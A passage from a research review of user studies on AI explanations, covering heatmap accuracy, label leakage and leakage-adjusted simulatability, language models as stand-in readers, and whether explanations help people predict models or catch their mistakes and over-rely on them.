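Baer and colleagues built heatmaps whose quality they controlled. In their artificial graphs, the class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The heatmap highlighted that stretch but didn't show which shape it contained, so people also had to look at the graph. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch.

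| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless, and making it less accurate had little further effect. The difference in scores between the 100% and 85% correct heatmaps could be chance. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study can't show how much any of them helped compared with none. People without one would probably have scored close to 50%, because the graphs also contained random peaks and valleys of similar size.

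Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted the model's label on at least 16 of the 20 test items, and many of the others stayed near chance. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of those 23 described the right one, nine described a wrong one and two had no answer. Some people had evidently learned to use the heatmap without being able to state the rule.

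Participants' sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That share was 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although nobody in either group correctly predicted more than 15 of the 20 items.

Written explanations can produce an even larger gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then did the same while also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had measured precision and generality on the same kind of question, but Hong and Roth required a guess every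 time.

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700.

Hong and Roth read this as a modest gain in people's ability to predict the model. It looks more like false confidence. The paper gives no separate confidence figure for wrong guesses, but the averages set a lower limit. Suppose every correct guess got the maximum rating of 5. The wrong guesses, 36.6% of the total, would then need an average of

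$$\frac{4.38 - 0.634 \times 5}{0.366} \approx 3.3$$

to bring the overall average to 4.38. So even in this most favourable case, people were slightly more confident in their wrong guesses with the explanation than they had been in all their guesses without it. Some of the increase may come from seeing the question a second time, since no group got a second look without an explanation.

The averages also combine very different kinds of follow-up question. When the follow-up added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% before the explanation to 82% after it. When it reversed an assumption behind the original question, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

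Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but could mislead when it included a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer. Hong and Roth give the example of an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which misled a participant into inferring that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Such details could lead people to switch from a correct guess to a wrong one.

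### Reading the label off the page

The largest recent gains came from explanations that people could read the answer from. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted how an AI would classify wines and mushrooms, each described by six attributes. Another 300 people were excluded because they failed a comprehension check. One group got a decision tree, a chart of yes/no tests that ends in a label. Another got weights to multiply each attribute by. The explanation was on the screen in some trials and hidden in others.

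People predicted 78.7% of the AI's labels for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines when they could see the tree, compared with 63.9% for each when it was hidden. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%, because the researchers chose items so that the tree and the AI agreed on 90% of them. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for people who had learned from weights. They predicted 72.3% of the wine labels from memory, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned from the tree.

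Bin Rawshan and colleagues then asked participants to change one attribute so that the AI would give the other label. For wine, people in the tree group succeeded 26.8% of the time and people in the weights group 43.6%. Being able to follow the tree to a label apparently did little to help people understand what would change it.

An extreme version of this problem is label leakage, where an explanation reveals the label without showing how the model reached it. Colin and colleagues illustrated it with an imaginary heatmap that encodes the model's label. People who saw it would predict the label perfectly but learn nothing about how the model works. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during the test. Another option is to show an explanation for each candidate class, as the HIVE study did in 2022.

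Leakage is almost unavoidable with written explanations. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a multiple-choice question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The model chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone who sees that explanation and the list of options can pick the model's answer without reading the question.

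Hase and colleagues count an explanation as leaking if a reader can name the label from it without seeing the input. They estimated that about 85% of the explanations people write for commonsense questions leak, as do about 97% of those for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't regard this as a fault, since a good reason for an answer usually points to the answer. But it means raw prediction accuracy mostly measures how plainly an explanation reveals the label.

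Their adjusted score works as follows. For each item $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the reader predicts the model's label from the input and explanation together, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same for the input alone. Let $k_i$ be 1 if the explanation leaks and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}(a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right),$$

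where $n_k$ is the number of items in each group. Subtracting $b_i$ removes the credit for labels that the reader could have guessed anyway. Averaging the two groups equally stops the leaking explanations from dominating just because there are more of them.

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak the model's label. Readers correctly predict all 90 of those labels with the explanation and 72 without it, a gain of 20 percentage points. For the other ten, they correctly predict four labels with the explanation and six without it, a loss of 20 points. Raw accuracy with explanations is 94%, a gain of 16 points, but the adjusted score is zero because it gives the two groups equal weight.

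The correction changed the ranking of real explanations. The table shows results for the commonsense questions. In the first row, the label to predict is the answer the people were explaining.

| Source of the explanation | Raw accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that explains the answer it has chosen | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| The same design, but the explanation doesn't depend on the chosen answer | 81.1% | −7.1 |
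| A model that writes a case for every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |

By raw accuracy, the model that explained its chosen answer did better than people. By the adjusted score, its explanations were no help.

The adjustment limits the effect of leakage on the score but doesn't remove it. An explanation that only repeats the label still earns a full point on any item the reader would otherwise have got wrong, as the marathon explanation did. When few explanations don't leak, half the score depends on those few items, which makes it noisy.

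Readers seem to prefer explanations that leak the model's label. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanation quality from online workers, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the label. The adjusted score did not correlate well with the ratings. If people judge an explanation by how clearly it points to a label, they may rate an explanation of a wrong label just as highly.

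### Language models as stand-in readers

The "reader" behind these adjusted scores was mostly T5, a language model that Hase and colleagues had trained to predict labels. Three of the researchers checked it by predicting labels themselves for 600 items. They agreed with T5 about leakage on 78% of the items, but T5 missed about a fifth of the explanations they thought leaked. They and T5 agreed less about whether an explanation had helped (rank correlation 0.29).

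Language models have since become common stand-ins for people because they are much cheaper. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these stand-ins can predict a classifier's labels well while largely ignoring the explanations. In their tests, a language model read a description of the classification task, some examples with the classifier's labels, and explanations, then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts. The classifier was right on half of the new texts.

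On several datasets, stand-ins scored above 70% when they had only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations. A stand-in that matched all 50 correct labels would still need to match 20 of the 50 wrong ones to score 70%. The prompt gave no information about those errors, so the most likely reason for the matches is that the same texts are hard for both models. Balancing right and wrong labels, as Hase and Bansal did, does not prevent this.

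Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. In a test on short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method described the "dentist" class with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712. Telling the stand-in to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations made the clearest difference on a set of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-in was less able to solve the task on its own.

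Poché and colleagues showed that replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" rewards explanations that leak the names. The labels are meant to make the stand-in learn what each class means, but once it can match a label to its real name, it can go back to classifying the texts itself. A made-up explanation that contained only the real name of the class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0, outscored every genuine method. They recommend including a deliberately leaky explanation like this in every such test, along with more of the classifier's errors. Their stand-ins were fairly small models that did not reason step by step. A larger one might make better use of explanations, or it might just be better at solving the task without them.

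Explanations help predict a model's answers partly by giving information about the question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three other language models would answer questions about a passage of text. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning about one question raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy in predicting that model's answer to a different question about the same passage by 18 to 24 percentage points. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, raised accuracy by 24 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18 points when it was predicting the other two models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

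Stand-ins also seem to benefit from explanations far more than people do. In the January study of self-explanations, Hong and Roth had two language models do a prediction task similar to the one its 28 participants did. Across explanations from three models, including GPT-4, the weaker stand-in improved by about 30 points and the stronger by about 15, while people improved by two points on GPT-4's explanations. The stand-ins may have been allowed to decline to guess, so part of their improvement could come from declining less often. On the items that people also answered, a stand-in's yes/no guess matched the person's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

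## Whether people who can predict a model also catch its mistakes

An explanation that makes the model's label obvious may not help people tell whether the label is right. Being able to predict the model could still help indirectly, because someone who knows that a model overvalues bathrooms can guess which homes it will overprice. But people who learn to reason like the model could also start to make its mistakes.

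### One model, four displays

In the largest test of this, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help, using eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway. The model predicted a price rather than a class, so its errors varied in size, but people could still predict, accept or correct its output.

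The simpler version of the model used two of the eight facts:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000.$$

The other version kept these weights and added weights for the remaining six facts. With one exception, the researchers used only apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. For each version, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the price. These four groups therefore got the same advice about the same apartments, and only the display differed. A fifth group had no model.

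In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, participants who had a model guessed what price it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Ten of the new apartments were ordinary, and the last was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, which was far too high, because it added the full value of every bathroom. The table shows the averages Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported for each group.

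| Display | Error in guessing the model's price (ordinary apartments) | Distance of own estimate from the model's price (ordinary apartments) | Own estimate, three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight inputs, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $1.36 million |
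| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $1.25 million |

People who saw the two weights predicted the model best by far, but they also came closest to repeating its worst mistake. Averaged over both versions, estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were about $125,000 higher when people saw the weights. The second experiment used 750 new people and prices a tenth as large, in case New York prices had confused participants, and its results were similar.

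Skill at predicting the model can't be the whole reason. The group that saw eight weights was the worst at predicting the model, but its estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were slightly closer to the model's price than those of either group that saw no weights.

Greater trust in the model doesn't explain the result either. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the model's weights gave estimates about $12,000 further from its price than people who didn't, although they would have done better to follow it. They stayed closer to its price only when it was badly wrong. In signal detection terms, that looks like worse discrimination rather than a greater willingness to accept the model's prices. However, the difference on ordinary apartments is small, and a similar one in the second experiment could be chance.

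The exception among the twelve was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two versions of the model priced it at about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. People with no model made better estimates than people with one, and people who saw the weights made the worst. On ordinary apartments, having a model cut the average error from $331,000 to about $237,000, and how the model was displayed made little difference.

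### Why the weights made mistakes harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights caused information overload, with the numbers drawing attention away from the apartment so that people overlooked its odd combination of rooms. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's price still on the screen. People who had predicted the model well would have been looking at a figure that was much too high.

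In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they had heard of a model, then revised their estimates after seeing the model's prices. Showing the model's weights no longer did harm. People may have noticed the three bathrooms because they had no model to look at yet, or they may have anchored on their own first estimates.

In a pilot for this experiment, participants gave a first estimate of an apartment's price, saw the model's price, revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. Those who saw the two weights soon began to give first estimates close to the model's price before seeing it. They had apparently learned the model's rule and were using it themselves. This helps on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were, but it can also lead people to adopt the model's mistakes.

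The fourth experiment tested the overload account more directly. Its 800 participants used the two-input model and didn't guess the model's price, which removed that anchor. Two invented apartments each had three bathrooms and one bedroom, one in 726 square feet and the other in 350. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

Without the message, people who saw the weights were again closer to the model's excessive prices than people who didn't. The reported test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.37 and 0.35 standard deviations for the two apartments, which are fairly small. With the message, the differences were about 0 and 0.17, and neither was statistically significant. This drop in the difference is probably real for the first apartment but could easily be chance for the second.

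So anchoring on a guess of the model's price isn't necessary for the effect. The evidence for overload is weaker. The message pointed out what made the price absurd, so it would help anyone who had missed it for any reason, including someone who had found the formula convincing and stopped looking. And in the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights gave lower estimates for the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw two, even though overload should be worse with eight.

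These experiments give little evidence about whether people knew they were unsure. Participants had to name a price every time, and someone who doubted the model but had no better figure might well have stayed close to the model's price. The large errors also all came from the model overvaluing bathrooms. Other kinds of explanation may affect attention differently. A list of attributes, for instance, describes the input itself, so it might lead people to look at the input more closely.

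### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

In their study of fat in plates of food, Buçinca and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation, ingredient lists and pictures of similar plates, in a prediction experiment and a decision experiment. The 183 people in the prediction experiment saw both kinds. The decision experiment had 102 other people, 65 of whom saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
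|---|---|---|
| Share who preferred this format when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred this format when making their own decision | 37% | 63% |
| AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision correct, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision correct, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

Both preferences and trust reversed between the two tasks. When predicting, 58% of participants had more trust in the AI that showed similar plates, but when deciding, 65% had more trust in the one that listed ingredients.

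People accepted 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations with ingredient lists, compared with 37% with similar plates. They also accepted three percentage points more of the right ones with the lists, but that difference could be chance. Similar plates therefore made people more cautious, and the discrimination measure $d'$ was about 1.1 with them and 0.8 with ingredient lists. A designer who ran only the prediction task would have missed this difference, concluding that the formats were equally informative and that people liked the similar plates. Asking people which format they liked for making decisions would have led the designer to choose the ingredient lists.

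It is less clear whether either format was better than no explanation. People were 46% accurate without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so the gain from 68% to 74% could have come entirely from people following it more often. The overall figures can neither confirm this nor rule it out, because they combine right and wrong recommendations.

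People were worst at predicting the AI's answer when its explanation was mistaken, and those items matter most for catching errors. They were right only 40% of the time with similar plates and 41% with ingredient lists, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The true fat content was on the screen, and many people probably just gave the answer it implied instead of predicting the AI's.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the difference between the tasks. People must think about the explanation to predict the AI well, but when making their own decisions they can skip it and accept the recommendation. People in the prediction experiment rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, which might explain why people making their own decisions were more inclined to skip them. They may also have taken an explanation that looked demanding as a sign of a competent AI.

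The researchers then watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, make the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues think talking made these participants engage with the explanations. That's plausible, but the group was very small and quite unlike the online workers. Many of the 11 also said mistakes were easier to spot with similar plates, yet they agreed with more of the AI's mistakes in that format. This was the opposite of the online result.

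### Asking for both labels

Asking the same people about both labels is a more direct way to compare the two abilities. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) did this as part of 19 studies with 50 people each. In the main task, people saw a photograph of a bird with four explanations, one for each candidate species, and chose the species they thought was correct. For two heatmap methods, they also chose the species they thought the model had predicted. The researchers hid the species' names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

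| Heatmap method | Model right: true species chosen | Model right: model's species chosen | Model wrong: true species chosen | Model wrong: model's species chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 69.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 50.4% | 32.0% | 30.0% |

When the model's label was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM explanations identified the model's choice about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they did no better than chance at identifying the true species.

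The BagNet results show that even reading the model's label from an explanation can be hard. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap is most strongly activated, so people only had to find the reddest of four heatmaps to identify its prediction. When the model was wrong, they identified its prediction 30% of the time. The heatmaps for the leading classes apparently looked alike to most people.

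In a second task, people saw one explanation at a time and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. This task also included two methods that match patches of the photograph to patches from earlier photographs. ProtoPNet shows a set of these matches, and ProtoTree arranges them as a series of yes/no steps. The last column below shows $d'$ calculated from the reported averages.

| Method, birds | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | $d'$ |
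|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |

Grad-CAM revealed the model's choice better than BagNet but gave people less help in telling right predictions from wrong ones. This doesn't establish that revealing the label makes it harder to judge, because on photographs of everyday objects Grad-CAM helped more than BagNet, with a $d'$ of 0.42 versus 0.04.

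Results for ProtoTree show that people can follow a model's reasoning without being able to judge it. Participants answered 86.5% of practice questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood how such a tree works. In a version of the task that asked for the first step they disagreed with, their accuracy was 52.8%, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the trouble was that their ratings of how similar two patches were barely matched the model's scores, with a correlation of only 0.06.

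Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations encourage trust even when the model is wrong. People did accept most of the wrong predictions, but some may just tend to say yes. The study can't show whether the explanations caused the acceptance, because it had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the species' names were hidden.

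The study was also a hard test because most participants presumably knew little about birds, so they could compare explanations but not check them independently. In the main task, they had to choose one of four species, so a score near 25% could come from people who knew they were guessing or from people who were confidently wrong.

Participants valued the explanations enough to say they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with larger margins for riskier uses. After they learned their scores, their ratings of how well they understood the method fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5, and several said they had expected to do better.

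### A pilot in which both scores were highest together

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, repeated the two-label test with 33 people and a new kind of explanation. Many recent image models mix information from the whole picture into their representation of each part, so an explanation can attribute evidence to a bird's head when it came from the wing. The new model, IsoPartFormer, processes each part of the bird separately and lets parts share information only in pairs. Its explanation shows how much each part and each pair contributed to the label.

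The researchers compared it with Grad-CAM and with two part-based models, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. People again chose among four species.

| Method | True species chosen, all photographs | True species chosen, model right | Model's species chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |

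Predicting a model and catching its mistakes were related to some extent here. IsoPartFormer ranked first on both and PDiscoFormer last on both, so an explanation that makes a model easier to predict doesn't necessarily make the correct answer harder to find.

The leads are small, however. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method. If so, IsoPartFormer leads Grad-CAM by 13 answers for the species the model predicted but by only three for the true species. The only significant difference that Tomczyk and colleagues report is between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer.

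The percentages also suggest that the model was right on about half the photographs. If so, people found the true species on roughly 30% of the photographs that IsoPartFormer got wrong, and on about the same share of those that Grad-CAM's model got wrong. People's lead with IsoPartFormer in finding the true species therefore seems to come from photographs that the model got right, where the true species and the model's species are the same. The pilot shows that the two scores can rise together, but it gives no sign that people became better at catching mistakes.

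The confidence ratings are more encouraging. With IsoPartFormer, people's average confidence was 2.95 when they got the true species right and 2.32 when they got it wrong. The gap was smaller for Grad-CAM and ProtoViT, and with PDiscoFormer people were slightly more confident when wrong. People who saw IsoPartFormer's explanations may have known better when they didn't know the answer. A larger study could test this by adding an "I don't know" option.

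### Spotting a wrong answer without finding the cause

Even people who can easily see that an answer is wrong may misjudge what the system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied AI systems that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer in a sentence. They secretly removed the colour from half the pictures before the systems processed them. They kept only questions that a system had answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale, so that the missing colour was the likely cause of every error.

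The 160 participants saw all the pictures in full colour. Half of them saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. They judged whether each answer was correct and rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for the greyscale items, averaged over the systems.

| Rated ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
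| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The explanations raised every rating, including the one for recognising colours, which the systems couldn't do because they had received the pictures in grey. The explanations helped to hide this fault by mentioning colours anyway. When asked what season a picture showed, one system answered "fall" because the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had presumably guessed that the trees were green.

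Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations create an illusion of competence. That seems fair for colour, but they hadn't removed the systems' ability to recognise shapes and materials, so some of the increase in ratings for those abilities may have been deserved. A better test of whether the explanations exposed the fault is whether they led people to rate colour further below the other abilities.

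The results on that test were mixed. Half the questions were about artificial scenes of coloured blocks and balls, and nearly all of these mentioned a colour. On these questions, explanations widened the gap between the colour rating and the average of the shape, material and scene ratings from about 0.3 to 0.65 points. On ordinary photographs, where few questions mentioned colour, explanations narrowed the gap from about 0.2 to 0.1 points. So explanations may have helped people a little in identifying the missing ability when the questions were already about colour.

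Participants saw greyscale and colour items mixed together, so the AI seemed to recognise colours well about half the time. This made the fault harder to find than it would be with a camera that was simply broken.

People had little trouble noticing the errors. Without explanations, they rejected 88% of the wrong answers and accepted 8%; with explanations, they rejected 90% and accepted 7%. They also noticed that the explanations of wrong answers didn't match the pictures, rating their consistency with the image between 1.5 and 2.0 out of 5 on average. Yet people who saw explanations still gave the systems more credit than people who saw none did. Their false confidence was in the system rather than in any particular answer, and it could matter later, on a question whose answer they can't check.

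Participants could also choose "I don't know" when judging whether an answer was correct. Those who saw explanations chose it 36 times for wrong answers and 48 times for right ones, compared with 51 and 67 times for those who saw only the answers. Each count is out of about 1,280 judgements, so people in both groups were rarely unsure. The pictures were easy to check, which left little doubt for explanations to reduce.

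## What happens to "unsure" answers when an explanation is shown

The participants in Sieker and colleagues' study could check an answer against the picture. People who can't do this have much more reason to say they are unsure, and an explanation may be the main thing that changes their minds.

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge vision-language models' answers to written questions about pictures. The participants couldn't see the pictures, much like a blind person who asks a phone what is in front of them. They read a question, the model's answer and usually its explanation, then said whether the answer was correct or incorrect, or that they were unsure. Half the answers were wrong.

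One question asked what time of day a photograph showed. The model answered "noon" and explained that the shadows suggested the sun was at its peak, and that a clock on the building indicated the time. The correct answer was "afternoon". The explanation makes the model's answer clear but omits the time on the clock.

### Two scores for an explanation

He and colleagues devised two automatic scores to warn people about explanations like this one. Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's details that match the picture. GPT-4o turns the explanation into $K$ yes/no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and then answers them from the picture. If $v_i$ is the answer to question $i$, then

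$$S_{\text{VF}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[v_i = \text{yes}\right].$$

Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other possible answers. GPT-4o blanks out every candidate answer wherever it appears in the explanation, which leaves a text $P$, and turns each candidate into a statement, such as "The photo shows noon". Another language model estimates the probability that $P$ entails each statement. If $h_0$ is the statement for the answer the model gave, and the sum covers all the candidates, then

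$$S_{\text{C}} = \frac{\Pr(P \text{ entails } h_0)}{\sum_{j}\Pr(P \text{ entails } h_j)}.$$

The explanation for "noon" had a visual fidelity of 0.50. With the answers blanked out, it entailed "noon" with probability 0.98, but it also entailed "afternoon" with probability 0.72, so its contrastiveness was only 0.57. The product of the two scores is about 0.29. Neither calculation uses the correct answer, so a system could show these scores to people in practice.

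He and colleagues compared their scores with older ones, including simulatability, which in this study means how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer once that answer is blanked out. Simulatability is nearly the same as the numerator of contrastiveness, and for "noon" it was 0.98. To measure how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, the researchers subtracted its average for wrong answers from its average for right answers. The table gives these differences, averaged over three models. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

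| Score | Everyday photographs | Photographs taken by blind people | Exam questions with pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Product of the two new scores | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |

An explanation that clearly points to an answer is apparently only slightly more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. Visual fidelity alone is hardly a better sign of a right answer, and most of the improvement comes from combining it with contrastiveness.

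The column for blind people's photographs is less reliable than the others because the answer key often omitted good answers. For example, GPT-4o's answer "downtown Toronto" counted as wrong because the key listed "tall buildings" and similar phrases. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's supposed errors with high visual fidelity and found that 12 were valid answers.

### What the scores did to people's judgements

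In the main experiment, 30 participants saw each version of the screen and judged ten answers each. They gained ten cents for a correct judgement, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "unsure". This is the penalised score with $\lambda = 1$, and the bonus could not fall below zero, so people had little reason to admit they didn't know.

He and colleagues report rates in enough detail to work out separately what people did with right and wrong answers. The table gives the counts for everyday photographs and the discrimination measure $d'$ calculated from them.

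| Shown with the answer | 150 wrong answers: reject / accept / unsure | 150 right answers: reject / accept / unsure | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 44 / 91 / 15 | 21 / 118 / 11 | 0.52 |
| Explanation and a random number | 50 / 76 / 24 | 27 / 104 / 19 | 0.49 |
| Explanation and the product score | 69 / 68 / 13 | 13 / 122 / 15 | 1.01 |

With the product score, accuracy among definite judgements rose from 59.1% to 70.2%, and over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, fell from 60.7% to 45.3%. The number of "unsure" judgements barely changed, so almost all of the improvement came from people rejecting answers instead of accepting them.

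The random number served as a control. Like the product score, it appeared on the screen as the AI's confidence in its explanation. It cut over-reliance by ten points, about two-thirds of the drop with the product score. But people who saw it also accepted fewer right answers and became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they had only become more distrustful. A drop in over-reliance therefore doesn't by itself show that a score helps people judge answers.

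Words sometimes worked better than numbers. When the screen listed which details GPT-4o had and had not been able to confirm in the picture, people accepted 45.3% of wrong answers, compared with 58.7% when they saw visual fidelity as a percentage. When the screen listed the other answers that the explanation would fit, people accepted as many wrong answers as when they saw contrastiveness as a percentage, and they rejected more right answers (16% compared with 8.7%).

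### One question, three stages

He and colleagues also ran a version in which people judged each answer three times. At the first stage, they saw only the question, the answer choices and the model's answer. The second stage added the explanation, and the third added a quality score or a description in words. The table shows the results for everyday photographs at each stage.

| Added at the third stage | "Unsure" at stages 1, 2 and 3 | Accuracy among definite judgements |
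|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity, number | 65.3%, 19.0%, 5.0% | 67.3%, 63.4%, 63.5% |
| Contrastiveness, number | 65.7%, 17.7%, 6.3% | 58.3%, 60.7%, 61.2% |
| Both, numbers | 77.3%, 38.0%, 9.7% | 58.8%, 54.8%, 64.2% |
| Average of the two | 86.0%, 35.3%, 6.0% | 54.8%, 63.9%, 63.5% |
| Visual fidelity, words | 67.3%, 19.7%, 3.7% | 59.2%, 59.3%, 62.3% |
| Contrastiveness, words | 63.0%, 17.0%, 8.7% | 64.9%, 63.1%, 59.5% |
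| Both, words | 70.7%, 23.8%, 8.3% | 47.1%, 57.9%, 64.7% |

He and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose as "unsure" judgements fell, but in three of the seven groups accuracy fell when the explanation appeared, and two groups ended with lower accuracy than they started with. Many of these changes could be due to chance, since first-stage accuracy was calculated from only 42 to 111 definite judgements per group.

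The first two stages were the same for everybody, so it makes sense to pool the groups. "Unsure" answers then fall from 71% to 24% to 7%, while accuracy among the remaining answers rises from 59% to 61% to 63%. Out of 2,090 judgements, the explanation alone increased the number of correct ones from about 363 to 958 and the number of wrong ones from about 248 to 623, or two and a half times as many. The extra judgements were worth having only if the harm from one wrong judgement is less than the good from about 1.6 correct ones.

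The drop at the third stage is harder to interpret because that was the only stage with a bonus. The main experiment suggests that a bonus greatly reduces "unsure" answers. Its explanation-only group saw the same material as people at the second stage here but could earn a bonus, and said "unsure" only 9% of the time instead of 24%. Their accuracy was about the same, at 59%. Some people at the second stage may also have been waiting for more information. So the fall from 24% to 7% could have had little to do with the quality scores.

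Payment can't explain the first drop in "unsure" answers, from 71% to 24%, since neither stage had a bonus. Nobody got a second look without an explanation, so some people might have given a definite answer anyway. But they had very little information at the first stage, and the explanation is the obvious reason so many stopped answering "unsure".

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

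Going from "unsure" to a definite judgement is reasonable if the explanation settles the question. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice when it doesn't. They gave 200 people explanations of simple models that predicted a patient's risk of disease. Each explanation came with two statements, one that it settled and one that it left open. People could mark each statement "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

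For example, one chart ranked measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) by how much they affected the model's predictions, but didn't show whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. So "cannot infer" was the correct response to the statement that raising someone's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk.

Each person judged eight statements, four of them open, but chose "cannot infer" only 1.875 times on average. Even if they chose it only for open statements, they gave a definite answer to more than half of those statements.

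The explanations that people understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most. For statements that the explanation settled, people answered 85% correctly with a map of how the prediction changed with two measurements, 68% with the ranking chart, 53% with an example of a change that would reverse the prediction, and 50% with a diagram or formula of the whole model. For statements that it left open, people did best with the example of a change, answering 39% correctly, and did significantly worse with each of the other three formats. This pattern comes from only four formats, so it may not hold for others. Individuals who understood the explanations better were no better or worse at spotting what was missing.

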